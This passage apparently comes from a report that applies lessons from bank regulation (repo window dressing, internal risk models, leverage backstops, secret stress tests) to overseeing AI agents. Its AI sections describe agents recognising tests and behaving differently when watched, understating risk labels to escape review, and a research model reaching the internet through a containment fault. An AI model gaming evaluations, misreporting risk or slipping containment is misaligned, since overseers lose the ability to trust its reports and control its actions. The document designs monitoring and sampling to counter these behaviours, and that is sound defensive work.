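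In the first month, the agent makes 150 refunds under the exemption and the sample contains no errors. This is only moderately reassuring. If 10% of 200 refunds were improper, a sample of 20 would have nearly a 90% chance of including at least one, but if 2% were improper, the chance would be only about a third. That may be good enough for small refunds, but if the exemption covers access to confidential records, the operator should check more instances of access, or all of them.

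In the second month the agent makes 100 refunds in the first ten days and the alarm goes off. The finance manager compares the refunds with the number of late parcels in the carrier's records, which the agent cannot change. Normally about 300 parcels a month arrive late and half of those customers get a refund. If 200 parcels have arrived late in the ten days, the share is still half and the carrier is probably the problem. If only 100 have, there have been as many refunds as late parcels, and the agent may be offering refunds that nobody requested or using the exemption for other complaints.

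Suppose the carrier is on strike and the agent keeps issuing ten refunds a day under the exemption. It reaches the cap of 200 on day 20. From then on, a person must again approve each refund. At three minutes each, this takes half an hour a day, and customers still get their money. If the agent had to refuse every refund after the cap, staff would soon press for a much higher cap.

The finance manager could raise the cap to 300 for the rest of the strike, with a separate expiry date so it returns to 200 afterwards. Before renewing the whole exemption after 90 days, the manager should also check whether refunds cluster just below $50 and whether staff have approved nearly all refunds above the cap without changes. If staff have done so, and the carrier's records support those refunds, the shop can reasonably write a wider rule for late parcels and keep the exemption for unusual cases.

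## Choosing when to measure: fixed dates, averages and random checks

The finance manager in the refund example reviews a random sample each month and gets an alert when use grows, but many overseers measure only on a fixed date known in advance, such as the last day of a quarter. This allows window dressing, which means changing behaviour around that date to make the measured figure look better. Some of the best evidence comes from repo, a kind of short-term bank borrowing.

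### How a bank can shrink for a day

A repurchase agreement, or repo, works like a secured loan: the borrower sells securities for cash and agrees to buy them back later for slightly more. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, gives the example of a securities dealer that borrows $10 million overnight at an annual rate of 2%. The dealer hands over US Treasury notes worth about $10.1 million and buys them back the next day for $10,000,556. The extra $0.1 million of notes protects the lender if the dealer fails to pay.

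Bassi, Behn and colleagues explain that repo borrowing makes a bank's balance sheet bigger, because the securities stay on its books and the cash is added. A bank with $3 of capital and $75 of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If it borrows $25 through repo, its exposure rises to $100 and the ratio falls to 3%.

Many repos last only one night, so the bank can get back to 4% by repaying the loan and not taking out another. It may have to sell securities to repay it, but Treasuries are easy to sell and buy back a few days later. A bank could not shrink its mortgage lending and restore it within a week.

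### American records from 2008 to 2014

Munyan used confidential daily records of the main American repo market from July 2008 to July 2014. On an average day, about $1.7 trillion of securities served as collateral for loans in this market. On the last day of a quarter, the total was $169.4 billion below its usual level, a fall of about 10%. By comparison, the market shrank by $76 billion in the turmoil of 2008.

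Nearly all of the fall came from banks based outside the United States. Dealers owned by European banks borrowed $150.9 billion (about 18%) less than usual on the last day of the quarter, and those owned by Japanese banks borrowed $8.8 billion (about 20%) less. Dealers owned by American banks borrowed $11.2 billion (1.5%) less, which is too little to distinguish from chance. European borrowing was down at the end of all 24 quarters in the data, while American borrowing was up at the end of 13 and down at the end of 11.

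Munyan attributes this to a difference in reporting rules. American banks had to report their average figures for the quarter as well as their figures for the last day, while the other banks reported only the last day's. An American bank that shrank for a few days would have barely changed its average.

The timing of the drop fits this explanation. European banks' borrowing was already $48 billion below normal on the fifth-to-last trading day of the quarter, and more than half of the full drop had reversed by the end of the first day of the next quarter. Borrowing did not dip on the last day of other months, so monthly events such as paydays are an unlikely cause. The banks also cut back mainly on loans backed by the safest securities, which are the cheapest to sell and buy back.

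The evidence suggests that lenders did not cause the dip. Money market funds provide much of the cash, but the money their investors withdrew at quarter-ends was less than a tenth of the fall in repo, and the funds were left with nearly $20 billion that they could not invest. Interest rates on repo also fell, whereas a shortage of lenders would have raised them. Loans from the same lenders to European dealers fell by 13.6% at quarter-end, while their loans to American dealers hardly changed.

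These tests are convincing evidence that the borrowers caused the dip. The evidence that they did so because of reporting rules is good but less complete. Nobody assigned banks to the two reporting rules at random, and Munyan had no rule change to study. Munyan accepts that other differences between countries may have contributed. The Japanese dealers also fit this explanation less well, because they showed no significant fall in the comparison within lenders, although their banks also reported only the last day's figures.

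Other evidence supports the role of reporting rules. European banks with less capital cut their repo more at quarter-ends, while American banks showed no such pattern. Munyan also looked at bank holding companies that file American reports, which include quarterly averages. High leverage was associated with quarter-end dips only at companies with a foreign parent, where a dip would improve the parent's own reports. This comparison holds the American filing rules constant, but it includes only 188 observations of foreign-owned companies.

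American banks seem to respond when an American rule uses a single date. The largest must hold extra capital, and the amount depends partly on their figures for 31 December. According to the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026), Berry, Khan and Rezende found that these banks cut their derivatives at year-end more than other banks did, so it is hard to argue that American banks simply have different habits.

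### How loan lengths reveal the motive

Bassi and colleagues found the same behaviour in Europe, using records of individual repo transactions by 36 large euro-area banks from September 2016 to June 2021. Repo on these banks' balance sheets fell by about 12.5% (€66 billion) before quarter-ends and by up to 25% (€132 billion) before year-ends.

The timing of each loan type's decline is the most informative detail. Two-week loans began to shrink ten or eleven trading days before the reporting date, one-week loans five or six days before, and overnight loans only in the last two days. A bank that cared only about the reporting date would follow this pattern, because a one-week loan that starts six trading days before the date is repaid in time, but one that starts three days before is still on the books. A general slowdown in business would probably have reduced all three at about the same time.

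This pattern shows that the borrowers or the lenders wanted the loans gone by the reporting date. Interest rates fell along with the volume of loans, as in the American data, which again points to the borrowers. Banks with leverage ratios in the lower half of the sample cut their repo by €1.7 billion more than the others at quarter-ends, and by a further €2.3 billion at year-ends. Differences in risk-weighted capital ratios had no such effect, which makes sense because cash has a risk weight of 0%, so borrowing it hardly changes those ratios.

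The banking industry has replied that the evidence of window dressing is weak. This objection is most persuasive at year-end, when clients trade less anyway and most banks report on the same day, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the reporting date from that of the season. According to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*, the Basel Committee's own research attributes only about half of the year-end contractions to window dressing.

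The evidence from loan lengths and interest rates makes the objection much weaker for repo at ordinary quarter-ends. The objection also matters less than it may seem for choosing a measurement date, since a 31 December figure that is unusually low because clients are on holiday misrepresents the rest of the year just as badly.

### Snapshots, month-ends and daily averages

Take a bank with capital of 3 and an exposure of 100 for the first 58 trading days of a quarter. It cuts the exposure to 75 for the last four days. On the last day its leverage ratio is 3/75, or 4.0%. Its average exposure over the 62 days is

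(58 × 100 + 4 × 75) / 62 = 98.4

so the ratio based on the average is 3/98.4, or about 3.05%. The four days of window dressing add a full percentage point to the snapshot and a twentieth of a point to the average.

Munyan warned in 2015 that regulators outside the United States were about to average the leverage ratio over the three month-ends of each quarter, and that banks would probably respond by window-dressing every month. The table shows what the bank would gain.

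| What the bank does | Last day of the quarter | Average of three month-ends | Daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cuts its exposure | 3.00% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| Cuts it for the last 4 days of the quarter | 4.00% | 3.27% | 3.05% |
| Cuts it for the last 4 days of every month | 4.00% | 4.00% | 3.15% |

The month-end average works well unless the bank adapts to it, in which case the measure fails completely. Under daily averaging, the bank would have to keep its exposure at 75 for 36 of the 62 days to report 3.5%. It would then actually be smaller for more than half the quarter, which is roughly what the rule is meant to achieve.

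A high daily average can still hide a day with little or no monitoring. Suppose a monitor covers all of an AI agent's actions on 61 days and none on the 62nd. If traffic is the same every day, average coverage is about 98%, but the agent has worked unmonitored for a whole day. A bank's creditors can usually tolerate one day of high leverage, whereas an agent can leak a customer database in a few minutes. An overseer of agents should therefore record the lowest daily coverage as well as the average.

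### The move to averages

Regulators have been moving towards averages. In March 2024 the Basel Committee consulted on changing how it scores global systemically important banks, whose failure could damage the world's financial system. A higher score means a higher capital requirement, and the score relied heavily on year-end figures. Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets* reports that the committee asked about averages of quarter-end, month-end or daily figures and preferred daily ones. The Basel Committee (2026) published its final amendments on 16 October 2026, together with a new consultation on the whole scoring method.

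The American version was still a proposal at the start of December 2026. The Federal Reserve published it in March and took comments until 18 June. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, now the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected it to be final soon, but gave no date.

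The proposal would set how often a bank measures an item partly by how easily the bank can change it. Derivatives, tradable securities and most dealings with other financial firms would count at their daily average. For assets that are hard to sell or value, and for claims on foreign borrowers, the bank would average monthly figures, because daily figures would cost more and add little. Banks outside the top group would average four quarterly figures, since they have less to gain from window dressing and fewer systems for daily reporting.

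The proposal would also reduce the reward for a small, well-timed change. One of the two scores that can set the extra requirement is currently divided into bands of 100 points, with each band adding 0.5 percentage points. The Federal Reserve has noticed that banks' scores tend to fall just below the top of a band, especially at year-end, much as banks' assets cluster below size thresholds. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets can reduce its required capital by $5 billion by finishing the year one point lower. With the proposed bands of 20 points and steps of 0.1 percentage points, the reduction would be at most $1 billion.

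Averaging affects banks beyond the extra reporting it requires. *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* suggests that it could calm the repo market at year-end but also reduce how much business banks can take on. A bank that can no longer lower its score by shrinking for a week has to hold more capital or stay smaller all year. Window dressing had been quietly loosening the original requirement, so whether this is a drawback depends on whether that requirement was set at the right level.

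An overseer of AI agents can use the same principle to decide how often to check each thing. Somebody can switch a monitor off or give an agent a new tool in seconds, so software should record those settings continuously. The list of people who own each agent's accounts changes slowly, so a monthly check is probably enough.

### Scheduled tests of AI agents

Developers usually test a model before they release it, and a company that uses agents might test them every quarter. A large advantage of these scheduled tests over watching ordinary work is that the tester can create rare but dangerous situations. An agent might work for a year without finding a password that it should not use, but a tester can include one in a test.

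A scheduled test measures behaviour only during the test, and people can prepare for it. A team that knows the date of an audit may postpone its riskiest jobs, put its most careful reviewers on duty and fix a faulty monitor the day before. Some of this is useful, since the monitor does get fixed, but the audit will make the rest of the quarter look better than it was. If long jobs tend to stop well before the audit while short ones continue until the previous evening, the team is probably planning around the date, as the banks did with their two-week loans.

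The agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. System cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and risks, have reported that models sometimes do this and occasionally mention it in their reasoning. Suppose an agent takes an improper action in 5% of ordinary tasks. If it recognises 60% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the measured rate is 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. The overseer cannot correct this figure without knowing how often the agent recognises a test. Counting the times it mentions one gives only a rough idea, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

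Unlike a bank's window dressing, recognising a test can also make an agent look worse, as it may have done in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. An agent that believes nothing in the test is real may do things it would refuse to do in ordinary work. So the overseer may learn little about ordinary work from a test that the agent has recognised, whether the result is good or bad.

More realistic tests should help. Operators can also sample the agent's real work continuously. If software picks actions at random from the gateway's log after the agent has taken them, the agent has no test to recognise and no date to prepare for. This sampling serves the same purpose as the daily average in banking. But it cannot stop an action that has already happened, and it will rarely include the unusual situations that a scheduled test can create, so most operators will need both sampling and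 scheduled tests.

Using both also lets the overseer look for window dressing. Earlier research on American banks measured it by the gap between a bank's quarter-end and quarter-average figures, and the same comparison works for agents. Suppose reviewers find improper actions in 10 of 500 test tasks and in 30 of 500 tasks sampled from real work. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the test tasks may have been easier. To check, the overseer can copy some real tasks into the test environment and run them again. If the agent behaves much better on the copies, something about the test setting is affecting it.

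### Random checks

The overseer also has to decide how much to sample. Let q be the chance that a reviewer checks any given action, and n the number of improper actions the agent takes. If the checks are independent of one another, the chance that at least one improper action gets checked is

1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 5% and n = 20, the chance of catching at least one instance is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. A low rate of checking is therefore fairly good at revealing a habit but very poor at catching a single event, where n = 1 and the chance is 5%. Actions that could do serious damage the first time need a check every time, before they take effect.

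To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 improper actions, the overseer would have to check about 14% of all actions. If an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and each check takes ten seconds, checking 5% takes a person about 14 hours and checking 14% takes about 39 hours. Varying the rate by type of action usually makes more sense. An operator might check 1% of file reads and 25% of payments, which would give a more than 99% chance of checking at least one of 20 improper payments.

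The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every improper action they check. If they recognise only 80% of them, and their mistakes are independent, the effective value of q drops from 5% to 4% and the chance of catching at least one of 20 improper actions drops from 64% to 56%. If the reviewers all misunderstand the same rule, they can miss all 20 even if they check every action.

Reviewers can easily break the assumption that the checks are independent without meaning to. They often find it easier to pick one session in 20 and read all of it than to read single actions from many sessions. This gives them a 5% chance of finding any of the 20 improper actions if all of them happened in one session, and about a 19% chance if they were spread over four. Reading whole sessions is useful because some actions look improper only in context, but the overseer should then count sessions instead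 of actions in the formula.

Independence also fails if the agent can tell which actions somebody will check. This could happen if a person reviews the chosen actions before they take effect and the agent notices the delay. Choosing actions from the log afterwards avoids the problem when the review can wait. The choice should come from a random number generator that neither the agent nor the team under review can see or influence. A reviewer who tries to pick actions at random by hand may well favour quiet afternoons and short sessions, and people will learn the pattern.

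The overseer can still announce the rate of checking. If a team knows that reviewers will read 5% of its agents' actions, but not which ones, it can improve its results only by improving the agents' behaviour on all of them. Keeping the choice of actions unpredictable is also usually much easier than keeping the content of a test secret.

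## Setting limits that do not depend on self-reported risk

An overseer who checks 1% of file reads and 25% of payments has judged payments to be riskier. Someone has to judge the risk of every kind of action, and the agent can often do this fastest because it has the details of the task. Bank regulators faced a similar choice in 2004, when they agreed to let banks estimate the risk of their own loans.

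### How a bank's own estimate sets its capital

The first Basel Accord, in 1988, had only five risk weights, so each covered a wide range of risks, and banks exploited this. Its successor, Basel II, let banks with approved internal models replace the fixed weights. Such a bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula turns the estimate into a risk weight.

The Basel II formula gives a typical company loan a risk weight of about 92% if the estimated chance of default is 1%, and about 70% if it is 0.5%. At the 8% minimum, the lower estimate reduces the capital required for $100 of lending from about $7.40 to $5.60.

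The bank benefits from a low estimate immediately, but a supervisor may need years of defaults to show that it was too low. With 200 such loans, an estimated default rate of 0.5% implies one default a year, while a true rate of 1% would produce about two. But even if the estimate is right, two or more defaults will happen by chance in about a quarter of years.

### German loans under internal models

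*The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses records of individual German loans to study how banks responded. Germany phased in the new approach from 2007, so the paper can compare loans under internal models with loans still under the fixed weights at the same time. A recession makes both kinds default more often, so it cannot easily explain a difference between them.

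In the 2016 working-paper version, Behn and colleagues report that banks underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A bank that predicted 100 defaults among 10,000 borrowers would have seen 150 to 200. Loans made under the model-based approach had significantly lower risk weights than other loans, even though they defaulted more often and lost more money.

A model built in good faith can also underestimate risk, particularly if its data come from good years. But banks charged higher interest on the loans they made under the new approach, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. The 2022 version adds that banks with more to gain underreported risk by more, and there is no obvious reason for innocent modelling errors to grow with the potential gain. This evidence doesn't show that anyone deliberately altered an estimate. A bank could get the same result by fixing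 only the models that produced inconveniently high estimates.

Large banks gained the most from the reform. Their capital charges fell, and they expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that had not adopted models. In a research brief on the study, Behn and colleagues conclude that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. Their comparison supports this conclusion for fixed weights, but gives weaker support for a leverage ratio, which ignores risk altogether.

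### Two backstops

The leverage ratio does not use a bank's own risk estimate, which limits what the bank can gain from a low one. The output floor, which the Basel Committee agreed in 2017, lets a bank use its estimates but prevents its total risk-weighted assets from falling below 72.5% of what they would be under the standard weights.

A bank with $100 of loans whose true risk weight is 50% needs $4 of capital at a requirement of 8%. If the bank's model produces a weight of 20%, the requirement falls to $1.60. A 3% leverage ratio still requires $3, so the bank reduces its capital requirement by $1 instead of $2.40. Because 3 is 37.5% of 8, the leverage ratio is equivalent here to a minimum risk weight of 37.5%. If the standard weight for these loans is also 50%, the output floor sets a minimum weight of 36.25% and requires $2.90.

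| Limits in force | Capital if the bank reports 50% | Capital if it reports 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted minimum only | $4.00 | $1.60 |
| With a 3% leverage ratio | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| With a 72.5% output floor | $4.00 | $2.90 |

Both backstops reduce the gain from a false report without anyone having to prove that it is false, though neither brings the requirement back to $4.

However, both apply to the bank's total, which can make them much weaker than they appear in the table. Suppose the bank also has $100 of company loans with a weight of 100%, which it reports correctly. Its true requirement is $12, and its reported requirement is $9.60. The output floor requires only $8.70 and the leverage ratio only $6, so the bank keeps the full saving of $2.40. To prevent understatement on one type of loan, a regulator needs a floor for that type. The Basel rules partly provide this by setting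 minimum values for some of the estimates that banks use in the formula.

### Simple rules and the risk-taking they can encourage

The best-known argument for simple rules is *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech by two Bank of England officials (Haldane and Madouros, 2012). A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics by running so that the angle of its gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros argue that regulators who face an uncertain future should likewise rely on a few robust rules. The first Basel Accord was 30 pages long and the third was 616. Over the same period, the number of calculations a large bank needed to make rose from single figures to several million. They argue that such detail gives banks "near-limitless scope for arbitrage".

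Haldane and Madouros also argue that banks have too little data for such complex models. A typical credit model uses 20 to 30 years of data, which covers barely one cycle of boom and crisis. In one experiment, they generated artificial share prices from a known process. With less than about two years of data, a simple model forecast risk better than a more complex model with the same form as the true process. The complex model did better only with more than 400 years of data. In *Taking uncertainty seriously*, Aikman, Galesic and colleagues similarly found that simple methods can work better when data are limited or extreme events are relatively common.

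Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention during the financial crisis. Before the crisis, the failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', but their risk-weighted capital ratios were not significantly different. According to a 2013 speech published by the BIS, banks' leverage rose before the crisis while their risk weights fell, so the official measure of risk was improving as banks became more fragile.

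But the result was reversed among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, while the leverage ratio was not a statistically significant predictor. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. The risks of small banks may be easier to measure, so the more detailed rule works better. Or the leverage ratio may have become less useful as a warning because American banks already had to meet one, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets.

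The second explanation is the main objection to relying on a leverage ratio. When the leverage ratio is the binding limit, a bank can take more risk without needing more capital. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets with a correct risk weight of 20%, and the leverage ratio requires it to hold $3 of capital. It could replace almost $22 of those assets with company loans weighted at 100% before the risk-weighted rule required more than $3. The loans would probably earn more, but they would also make the bank more likely to fail.

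Haldane and Madouros accept this objection and recommend putting the two ratios on a more equal footing. A bank that takes more risk then reaches the risk-weighted limit, while a bank that underreports its risk reaches the leverage limit. They think a 3% leverage ratio is too low, and estimate that about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms in the crisis. Guarding against failure among the largest banks would have required a ratio above 7%.

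The crisis evidence strongly supports keeping a leverage ratio alongside internal models. It is weaker support for relying on the ratio alone, because many of the large banks in the sample had no leverage requirement before the crisis and so had no reason to adjust their behaviour to one.

### Where the two backstops stand in 2026

The European Union has required a leverage ratio of at least 3% since 2021, and more for its largest banks. It is phasing in the output floor, which is 55% in 2026 and reaches 72.5% in 2030. Some loans get temporary relief until the end of 2032. At 55%, the floor in the earlier example requires only $2.20, so the leverage ratio is the stricter limit for now.

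The United States sets a stricter floor. Under the Collins amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank Act, a bank that uses models to calculate its capital requirement must meet at least the full requirement under the standard approach, so using a model can raise its requirement but not lower it below the standard figure. American regulators were still revising their wider capital rules at the start of December.

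They have, however, already relaxed the leverage ratio for the largest banks. Since April 2026, these banks' parent companies have needed a ratio of 3% plus half of the international capital surcharge for systemically important banks. A company with a 2% surcharge, for example, now needs 4% instead of 5%. The regulators argued that the old ratio had become the binding limit too often and discouraged banks from holding safe assets such as Treasuries.

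### An agent's own label

An agent may describe an action as routine when it asks for permission, and an operator may use that label to decide how much review the action gets. The label can be useful, since the agent may have noticed something the monitor missed. But it should not alone determine the amount of review, for the same reason that a bank's estimate of its own risk should not alone determine how much capital it must hold.

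The Collins amendment suggests a workable rule. The gateway sets a minimum level of review from facts it can check itself, such as the amount of a payment and whether the recipient is new. The agent's label can raise that level but cannot lower it. A $900 payment to a new supplier goes to a person for review even if the agent calls it routine. A $40 payment to a known supplier also goes to a person if the agent reports that the invoice looks odd.

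Under this rule the agent gains nothing by understating a risk that the gateway can measure. It may still gain from not reporting other risks, because a warning delays its work. If its training rewards only fast, finished work, it may learn to give fewer warnings. An operator can reduce this effect by answering warnings quickly and not counting the delay against the agent's performance.

The operator can also test the labels by comparing predictions with results, as Behn and colleagues did with the banks' estimates. Suppose the agent says that its routine actions have a 0.5% chance of being wrong. Reviewers should then find about two errors in a random sample of 400. If they find six, the estimate is probably too low, since they would find six or more only about 2% of the time if it were accurate. The operator should then check whether the gap is widest where a routine label avoids the most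 review. If it is, that would suggest that the reward for a low estimate has influenced the labels, though it would not show that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

### Caps on spending, data and permissions

A fixed cap applies no matter how safe an action appears. The caps in the refund exemption limited how often an agent could skip review, but an operator can also cap what an agent does in total, including actions that have passed review. A spending cap works best when the account itself enforces it. An agent with a prepaid card that holds $500 cannot spend $5,000, even if every monitor misjudges the purchase.

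The operator can cap the volume of data that leaves the network each day or the number of customer records an agent can open. The operator can also cap permissions by listing actions the agent can never take in a given role, such as creating accounts or deleting backups. Neither the agent nor a user in the middle of a conversation can get an item removed from the list by giving a good reason. Only someone with separate authority can change the list.

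These caps share the leverage ratio's weakness of treating unequal risks as equal. A cap of 100 megabytes a day may stop a harmless video but let through a tiny file that contains every password in the company. An agent limited to 20 emails a day may add more recipients to each one, so that a single mistake reaches more people. Operators should therefore keep risk-based review alongside the cap, as Haldane and Madouros recommend for banks. When an agent is often close to its cap, operators should also watch for changes in the size and sensitivity of its actions.

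If an operator normally spends $2,000 of a $10,000 monthly limit, another $8,000 in improper payments could go through before the limit blocks any. Separate caps for each type of spending would reduce that slack, but somebody would have to maintain each cap.

### OpenAI's limits on training

OpenAI now applies fixed limits of this kind to models still in training. It published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026, after the July break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the company believes it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at the research stage. OpenAI therefore trains its most capable models without live internet access.

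OpenAI enforces these limits in three layers. Sandboxes restrict the files, tools and network connections that a model can use. Virtual machines separate each job from the computer it runs on, and controls at the edge of the network cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has its strongest models test these barriers continually. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and automatically stops the job.

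A central halt provides a further limit. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that can stop model output in any research job within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The company enforces the halt in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. If the halt system fails, output from frontier models also stops. An operator of ordinary agents could copy this default fairly easily by having the gateway block all actions when it cannot reach the system that authorises them.

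A large group of agents can still do a lot in thirty-five seconds. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on one mathematics problem. If each acted every five seconds, they would take 70,000 actions before the halt took effect.

The 35 seconds also start only when a person decides to stop the job or the monitoring system triggers a stop. On 20 September a research model gained limited internet access through a fault in its containment. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI's August policy required staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of its most serious kind of alert. If this was such an alert, the stop came late. Most of the delay was in deciding to stop the job, and an automatic halt could have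 shortened that time in a way that a faster halt would not have.

OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, also proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such documents may well improve decisions, but they are a developer's own account of its risk, whereas limits on network access still work if that account is wrong.

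OpenAI loosens the limits once its staff start using a model for their own work. The model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code, and OpenAI relies more on alignment, classifiers and monitoring. By default, employees who use its coding agent must also use a separate automatic review, which sends potentially risky actions back to them. OpenAI also monitors all use of frontier models at this stage.

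### What caps cost in useful work

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that meeting the company's new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, its largest planned run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company gave safety and alignment work priority in the move. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

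Most operators will face smaller costs, which they can estimate before choosing a cap. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 legitimate purchases a month from an account that holds $50,000. A daily cap of $500 holds up 30 of them, and a person paid $60 an hour spends ten minutes approving each one. The cap then costs $300 a month, leaving aside the delay to the work. It lowers the most the agent could lose in one day without approval from $50,000 to $500, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such a loss is above about 0.6% a month.

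Lowering the cap to $100 might delay 250 purchases and cost $2,500 a month, $2,200 more than the $500 cap. It would reduce the largest possible daily loss by only another $400, so it would pay for itself only if the agent lost the full $500 on at least six days a month. An agent that unreliable should probably not be making purchases.

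## Deciding how much of a test to reveal

An agent that knows the exact size of its spending cap still cannot exceed it. Revealing a test is riskier, because the agent or the people who build it may use the details to pass without making the agent any safer. But an agent that knows too little about what its overseer wants may avoid useful work. Bank regulators face the same trade-off with stress tests, which estimate how much capital a bank would lose in a severe recession.

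### A model of a secret test

Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, imagine a bank that can buy a safe asset or a risky one. The safe asset always pays $1. The risky one pays $2 in normal times and w in a crisis, where w is between $0 and $1. The bank knows w, but the regulator sees only a noisy signal of it, which represents the prediction of the regulator's model.

The regulator announces a pass mark, the bank chooses an asset, and then the regulator runs the test. A bank with the safe asset always passes. A bank with the risky asset passes only if the signal reaches the pass mark. If it fails, it has to switch to the safe asset and bears an extra cost, such as a fall in its share price.

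Suppose a crisis has a probability of 10%. The bank's expected gain from choosing the risky asset over the safe one is

u = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1w − 1 = 0.8 + 0.1w

This is always positive, so the bank would always like to buy the risky asset. But if a crisis leaves the bank short of cash, it also costs society $8.50, for example because the bank stops lending. Society's expected gain is therefore

v = u − 0.1 × 8.5 = u − 0.85 = 0.1w − 0.05

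which is positive only when w is above 0.5. Below that value, the bank wants the risky asset and society doesn't.

If the regulator reveals the signal in advance, the bank knows whether it will pass. It buys the risky asset whenever the signal is high enough, even if it knows that w is only 0.1 and the regulator's model has overestimated it. Leitner and Williams call this gaming the test.

If the signal is secret, the bank has to consider the risk of failing. Let q be its chance of passing and suppose that failure costs it $0.85. It buys the risky asset if

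q × u ≥ (1 − q) × 0.85

At w = 0.5, u is also 0.85, so the bank buys only if its chance of passing is at least one half. Assets with a higher w are more likely to produce a good signal, so the bank buys only those above a certain value. Secrecy makes the bank act on what it knows about the asset. But if the pass mark is too high, even a good asset is unlikely to pass, so the bank avoids some investments that would have benefited society.

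To compare the two policies, suppose every value of w is equally likely and the signal, which also runs from 0 to 1, is as accurate as the one in Leitner and Williams's charts. With a pass mark of 0.5, an asset then passes with probability 0.25 + 0.5w. The table shows society's expected gain per $1,000 invested, compared with always buying the safe asset.

| Pass mark | Lowest w at which the bank buys if the signal is secret | Society's gain if secret | Society's gain if revealed |
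|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.40 | $8.70 | $4.13 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | $8.33 | $4.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.95 | $1.28 | $3.50 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, secrecy leads the bank to buy exactly the assets society wants it to, and doubles the gain. A slightly easier test is better still because the regulator blocks fewer good assets, although the bank also buys a few that are slightly harmful. With a pass mark of 0.7, secrecy deters the bank from buying nearly all risky assets, and revealing the signal is better.

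Leitner and Williams prove that secrecy is better than full disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely. They assume that the bank gains nothing from the risky asset at its lowest value. That isn't true in this example, but the calculation still gives the same ranking.

### When some disclosure is better

Keeping the pass mark secret works only if failing the test costs the bank enough. If failure costs it $0.20 instead of $0.85, a bank at w = 0.5 buys the risky asset even when its chance of passing is only 19%. To deter harmful purchases, the regulator has to raise the secret pass mark to about 0.66. This also blocks many good assets, and society's gain falls to $4.87.

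The regulator could instead use a pass mark of 0.5 and tell the bank only whether the signal is above 0.65. If it is, the bank knows that it will pass and buys the asset whatever its value. If it isn't, the bank is less confident and buys only if w is at least 0.32. Society's gain is then $5.62, compared with at most $4.17 under full disclosure. But the regulator must commit to this rule in advance. Otherwise it would be tempted to report a low signal every time, and the bank would stop believing its reports.

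Full disclosure can work better than secrecy when very different banks face the same pass mark. Suppose half the banks lose nothing by failing, while failure would ruin the other half. Under secrecy, the first half always buy the risky asset and the second half never do, so the average gain is at most $2.08. If the regulator reveals the signal, every bank buys when it knows it will pass, and the average gain is $4.17. Leitner and Williams prove a similar result for banks that differ enough, provided disclosure by itself produces a large enough gain.

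Policymakers have suggested that a regulator who publishes its model should raise capital requirements to make up for banks gaming it. The paper's model supports this only in some cases. For example, when failure costs the bank $0.20, the best pass mark is lower under full disclosure (0.5) than under secrecy (0.66).

### The published test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy American mortgages from lenders and guarantee them. A 1992 law required their regulator, OFHEO, to give them a stress test and disclose the model behind it. OFHEO began running the test in 2002 and published every scenario, equation and parameter estimate. The test never exposed the companies' massive shortage of capital, and the government took control of both in September 2008.

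Money and Banking's *Transparent stress tests?* cites the OFHEO case as evidence that firms game published tests. The researchers it quotes, Frame, Gerardi and Willen, instead call compulsory disclosure "one potential reason" why OFHEO's approach was static. They also blame legal limits on the scenarios and the companies' political power, and say the three together made the capital rule extremely difficult to change. A secret model that nobody updated could well have missed the same shortfall. The case is therefore better evidence that publishing a test can make it hard to change than that the companies gamed it.

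### The Federal Reserve opens its stress test

For years the Federal Reserve described its stress test models only in broad terms. In 2019 it began publishing more about their equations and showing how they treated some hypothetical loan portfolios. Leitner and Williams warn that even these examples could lead many banks to choose the portfolios whose results they can predict, leaving them exposed to the same risks.

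The results have mattered more since 2020, when the Federal Reserve began using them to set part of each large bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital ratio falls from 12% to 9% in the test and it plans to pay dividends worth 0.5%, it needs a buffer of 3.5% on top of the minimum. A small change in the model can therefore cost a bank a lot of money.

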